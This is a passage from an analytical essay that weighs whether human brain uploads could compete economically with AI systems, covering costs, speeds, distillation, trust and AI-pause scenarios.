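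Slowness would also rule out Hanson's fastest growth. He expected a typical upload to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that its training stayed useful. If the economy doubled every month, such an upload would have to think at least 1,200 times faster than a person. At human speed, an upload would see the economy double 120 times during ten years of training. An upload at a thirtieth of human speed would have one day of thought per doubling, too little to run a factory that copies itself every month.

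Some of Caplan's worries also depend on speed. He calculated that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a human year, the yearly risk would be about 40 percent. At a thirtieth of human speed, a 25-year generation would last 750 calendar years.

Hanson's forecast would still hold even if uploads never improved their own minds. Shulman's argument depends on emulations becoming more efficient, which could happen without them becoming smarter. If efficiency stopped improving too, uploads would become cheaper only as fast as hardware did, and a head start would matter much less. A rival two years behind the first team would have its own upload long before either team could sell an upload's work at a profit.

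## Comparing uploads with AI systems

Hanson's forecast assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. If AI comes first, buyers will compare an upload with an AI system rather than a salaried professional.

### Which is likely to come first

Schons and his colleagues spent more than 3,500 hours researching emulation, and he finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. If scientists first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, perhaps until the 2090s. A faithful copy of a particular person might take longer than a convincing model of a human brain.

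Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Respondents thought a brain simulation more likely than a machine-learning system to be conscious in principle, by 88 percent to 70. But their median estimate of the chance that the first conscious system would be a brain simulation was only 15 percent, against 50 percent for machine learning. The survey probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. It also concerned consciousness, so it gives no direct estimate of when an upload could do a job. Still, 89 percent of respondents thought conscious computer systems unlikely to arrive before human-level AI.

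AI systems already do some of the work an upload would be paid to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

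The trend is more certain than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the results, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured length is 10 hours, the true length could be between about 4 and 23 hours.

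Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times those that models completed 80 percent of the time at OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google.

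Even so, AI appears to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. After reading the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Even if their forecast is 15 years too early, AI will reach that level before Schons's date for a human emulation.

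Capable AI might also bring uploads sooner. It could trace neurons in the scans and write much of the software, but laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature, and somebody still has to slice, stain and photograph the brain. The 2026 LessWrong memo estimates 3 to 12 months for working out how neurons change, 2 to 4 for testing the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 for scanning a person, or 7 to 20 months if the stages run one after another. Schons doubts that AI would help so much, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps. Either way, the first upload would enter a world that already had AI able to do most of the upload's work.

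### The price of the same work

By the memo's estimate, one upload would need 20,000 H100s. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. If future models need 100 chips per copy, the 20,000 chips could still run 200 copies. An upload without pruning would need 44,000 chips, enough to run 2,750 to 5,500 copies of a present-day model.

The memo also compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word briefing. The text is about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which cost 3 to 9 cents for an AI to produce at $10 to $30 per million tokens. If an upload running at human speed takes three hours, the briefing costs $120,000 at the memo's figure of $40,000 an hour, more than a million times as much.

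That figure compares the price of the AI's final text alone with the price of the upload's reading, thinking and writing. An AI system may use many more tokens to research the subject and revise its drafts, and a person may have to check the result. The table adds these costs.

| Who writes the briefing | Cost | Upload's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AI, final text only | 3 to 9 cents | 1.3 to 4 million |
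| AI, using 100 times as many tokens | $3 to $9 | 13,000 to 40,000 |
| The same, with an hour of checking by a $200-an-hour professional | $203 to $209 | About 580 |
| The professional alone, in three hours | $600 | 200 |

Most of the million-fold gap thus depends on how much thinking and checking the AI's work needs. Comparing the number of copies has a similar weakness, since an AI copy can serve several customers at once but may fail at something any competent employee could do. Even with these adjustments, the upload isn't competitive, because at a thirtieth of human speed its briefing would take 90 hours and cost $3.6 million.

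Waiting for cheaper chips would not help an upload compete with AI much either, because an AI system running on the same chips would also get cheaper. Each fall in hardware prices brings the cost of running an upload closer to a human worker's salary, but it helps the upload catch up with AI only where the AI still needs expensive human help. Otherwise, emulation software has to improve faster than AI software.

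### Shrinking the upload

On the most hopeful estimate, distilling an upload into a smaller network would cut its cost to about $44 an hour. The upload could then write the briefing for $133, less than a quarter of the professional's fee but 1,500 to 4,400 times the price of the AI's text alone.

The memo's author doubts that distillation would ever close this gap, because a faithful imitation of a person inherits the brain's inefficiencies. Evolution had to build the brain out of living cells, and much of what the brain does, such as controlling the body, is irrelevant to abstract work. AI developers can leave those functions out. They can also use distillation, so a better method of shrinking networks would make AI cheaper too.

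This argument is weaker where a person has to check the AI's work. With checking included, the AI's briefing costs just over $200, so a distilled upload whose work needed no checking would be cheaper. But the buyer would have to trust that the upload thinks as the original person did, which is harder to establish after distillation.

How hard it is to train a network to imitate an upload depends partly on the training data. Engineers will collect useful data quickly if they can record the activity inside each brain region and train a small network to replace that region, but far more slowly if they can use only what the upload says and does. A network could probably learn to imitate a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost. To learn how that person's beliefs change over several years, it might need records from a full upload that had lived through those years. Running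 a full upload for a year at human speed would cost $1.1 billion. At a thirtieth of human speed, a year of the upload's experience would take 30 years and cost $34 billion. The engineers would also be putting a person through years of life to produce training data.

### Specialised tools and the person in charge

Even without human-level AI, uploads might have lost to simpler machines. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, thought that a general mind could not compete with machines built for particular jobs, which "would soundly beat it in the marketplace". On this view, an employer does best with specialised tools and a person to direct them. Uploads would never catch up if every advance that improved them improved the tools just as much.

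In a footnote to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern replies that the tools keep getting faster but the person does not. Suppose a project needs H hours of human direction and W hours of work by tools. If the tools become k times faster and the director thinks at speed ratio s, then

time taken = H/s + W/k

The project takes 100 hours at first, 10 for the person to direct the tools and 90 for the tools to do their work. When the tools become 100 times faster, it takes 10.9 hours, and the person accounts for 92 percent of that time. Even faster tools would save less than an hour more, so the employer has a growing reason to replace the person. A general mind that is even slightly better at directing the tools will get the job, although each tool beats it at that tool's own task. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where firms have already removed people for being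 too slow.

The reply applies to both uploads and AI systems, provided they are fast. An upload at five times human speed would cut the project from 10.9 hours to 2.9. One at a thirtieth of human speed would be a worse bottleneck than the person it replaced and would lengthen the project to 301 hours, three times as long as it took before anyone improved the tools.

In 2026 the reply is mainly an argument for AI systems. The models METR tested can write software and assess philosophical arguments, so they are broader than the narrow tools Szabo had in mind, and companies already use them to direct other programs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent AI research from accelerating further. The models' poor results on judgement tasks suggest that people still have something to contribute.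 For now, though, a company that needs human judgement can hire a living person, who thinks at least as fast as a slow upload and costs less than a six-hundredth as much.

### What only an upload could offer

An upload might still be worth having because of who it is. A family might want a particular person back, or a foundation might want its founder to keep making decisions. An AI system trained on letters and recordings could imitate the person for much less, but many of these buyers would not accept an imitation. Their demand for uploads would last, though it probably would not be large enough to change the economy.

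A more ambitious hope is that people could trust uploads with work they would not trust to AI. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a LessWrong discussion of a plan to produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The participants were davidad, Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the organiser, jacobjacob. davidad is the online name of Dalrymple, who had earlier expected scientists to finish simulating the worm by 2020. Under the plan, uploaded volunteers would do AI safety research, running faster than biological humans so that the research could keep up with AI.

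davidad starts from the speed of thought. People react so quickly that the signals inside their neurons must be electrical, because chemicals diffuse too slowly to travel far. Electrical signals depend on cell membranes, so a scan can ignore much of what is inside the cell. But membranes contain dozens of important kinds of protein, which respond to different signals at different speeds, and the scan would have to measure how much of each kind is present throughout the brain. davidad was about 70 percent confident that these proteins would be a major obstacle.

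He also estimated the cost of the scanning equipment. The human brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling the tissue 11-fold in each direction, so that microscopes can see fine detail, increases this to 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope scans about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take roughly 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

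X-rays from particle accelerators could do the imaging much faster and more cheaply, with about $3 billion in equipment, but they can barely tell different proteins apart. This method would work only if scientists could infer the proteins from the sizes of synapses and the shapes and locations of neurons, and testing that would require some of the slower scans first.

The plan is meant to get research done faster, so it would make little sense with a slow upload. Even an upload that ran at human speed without rest would work only as many hours as four or five human researchers, while costing as much as about 2,800 of them.

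A reader of the discussion raised the more basic problem that the argument from fast reactions covers only thoughts that take a few seconds. Research requires much longer thought, which may depend on lasting changes at synapses. Without those changes, the uploaded researchers might resemble the amnesia patient Henry Molaison, a possibility that jacobjacob said davidad had acknowledged.

As for trust, Sandberg argued in the discussion that people know roughly how human minds work, and that those minds' failures are "usually human, all too human". davidad added that a network trained to imitate human behaviour might act quite differently in an unfamiliar situation. A model built from the brain's own mechanisms gives better grounds for predicting what it will do in such a situation.

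The memo raises several objections. Small errors in the rules of plasticity could alter an upload's personality, much as drugs can. Developers can design, inspect and repeatedly test an AI system, while the makers of an upload have to accept the mind they copied. A person who was trustworthy in ordinary life might not remain so after being copied and given great power. AI developers could also study an upload as a specimen of human values, but they can interview living people or consult language models trained on human writing for far less money. Schons took up emulation hoping to make AI safer, but has become less sure of that motive because AI is advancing so fast.

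The dispute depends partly on how well anyone can check an upload. Sandberg's argument applies only if the copy is accurate. At a thirtieth of human speed, observing the upload for six months of its own life to confirm this would take 15 years, which might be longer than it took to build.

### If governments paused AI development

Governments might agree to stop developing more capable AI, which would give emulation time to catch up. Suppose the agreement has the same small chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts T months is then about

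e^(−hT)

If an agreement lasts ten years on average, h is 1/120. If governments sign it once AI is good enough to help finish an upload within a year, it has about a 90 percent chance of lasting until the upload is finished. If they sign it earlier and the upload takes 20 years, the chance falls to 14 percent. Uploads are therefore most likely to benefit from a pause that begins late, when powerful AI can already do the research.

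Research done before the pause could also help, but only in a narrow range of cases. If it brings the upload forward by Δ months, it makes a difference only when the agreement would have collapsed during those months. For a small Δ, the chance of that is about

hΔ × e^(−hT)

The memo's author estimates that spending $100 million now would shorten a 12-month project by 0.3 months. The chance that this would get an upload finished before the agreement collapses, rather than too late, is highest when the agreement lasts, on average, as long as the upload takes to build. Even then, the chance is less than 1 percent.

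The author also puts a 10 percent chance on uploads being useful for safety, and a 10 percent chance on countries agreeing to a pause if they are, so the chance of both is 1 percent. Both figures are guesses, and someone who put each at 50 percent would get 25 percent.

A pause on developing new AI systems would not make uploads cheap, and it would leave existing AI systems in use. An upload's owner would therefore need a reason to prefer it to those systems, such as a belief that modifying a human mind would be a safer route to greater intelligence than building a new AI system. That route would require redesigning the mind, which nobody yet knows how to do. A slow upload could give careful advice during the pause, but so could the person it came from, if that person had survived the scan.

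### What research on uploads could do for AI

Emulation research might affect the world more than the first upload does. Scientists will learn to model the brain in pieces, such as single neurons, small circuits and the rules by which synapses change. AI developers could use many of these models before anyone emulates a complete brain.

A critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks emulation research is harmful overall because it could help AI developers. Making an upload requires discovering how the brain learns. A discovery good enough for an upload is probably good enough to improve AI, and AI companies have the staff and computers to exploit it first. It would be difficult to keep secret because many specialists would have to work on the project for a long time. Even a project that failed halfway could have made AI more powerful.

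Some ways of finishing an upload sooner would make the problem worse. For example, if scientists don't know how a part of the brain works, they can train an artificial network to do its job. The result might behave like a human for 30 seconds, then less and less like one as its artificial parts learned in ways that no human does. It would be a capable AI system with some human parts, and the usual reasons for trusting a human would no longer apply.

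The critic concedes that little seems to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have managed to emulate. The memo's author reaches a more reassuring estimate, that another $100 million for emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The average effect could be this small even if there is a small chance of a much larger one. A single discovery about learning might matter a great deal if AI progress had stalled on a problem that brains solve well, such as learning from a few examples, but AI is currently improving quickly without such help.

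The danger also depends on what the researchers study. A map of the brain's wiring may reveal little about how the brain learns. A frozen emulation that stayed coherent for a minute might be about as useful as a language model, which companies already have. The brain's learning rules are more sensitive, and an upload could not do lasting work without them.

Large projects to model parts of the brain's behaviour are already under way. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, though questions remain about whether the plan is feasible or useful. If data collection stays on schedule, it will finish in the early 2030s, well before Schons expects a human emulation. Any boost such projects gave to AI would be an effect of the research, not of the first upload, because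 it would happen even if nobody ever completed an upload.
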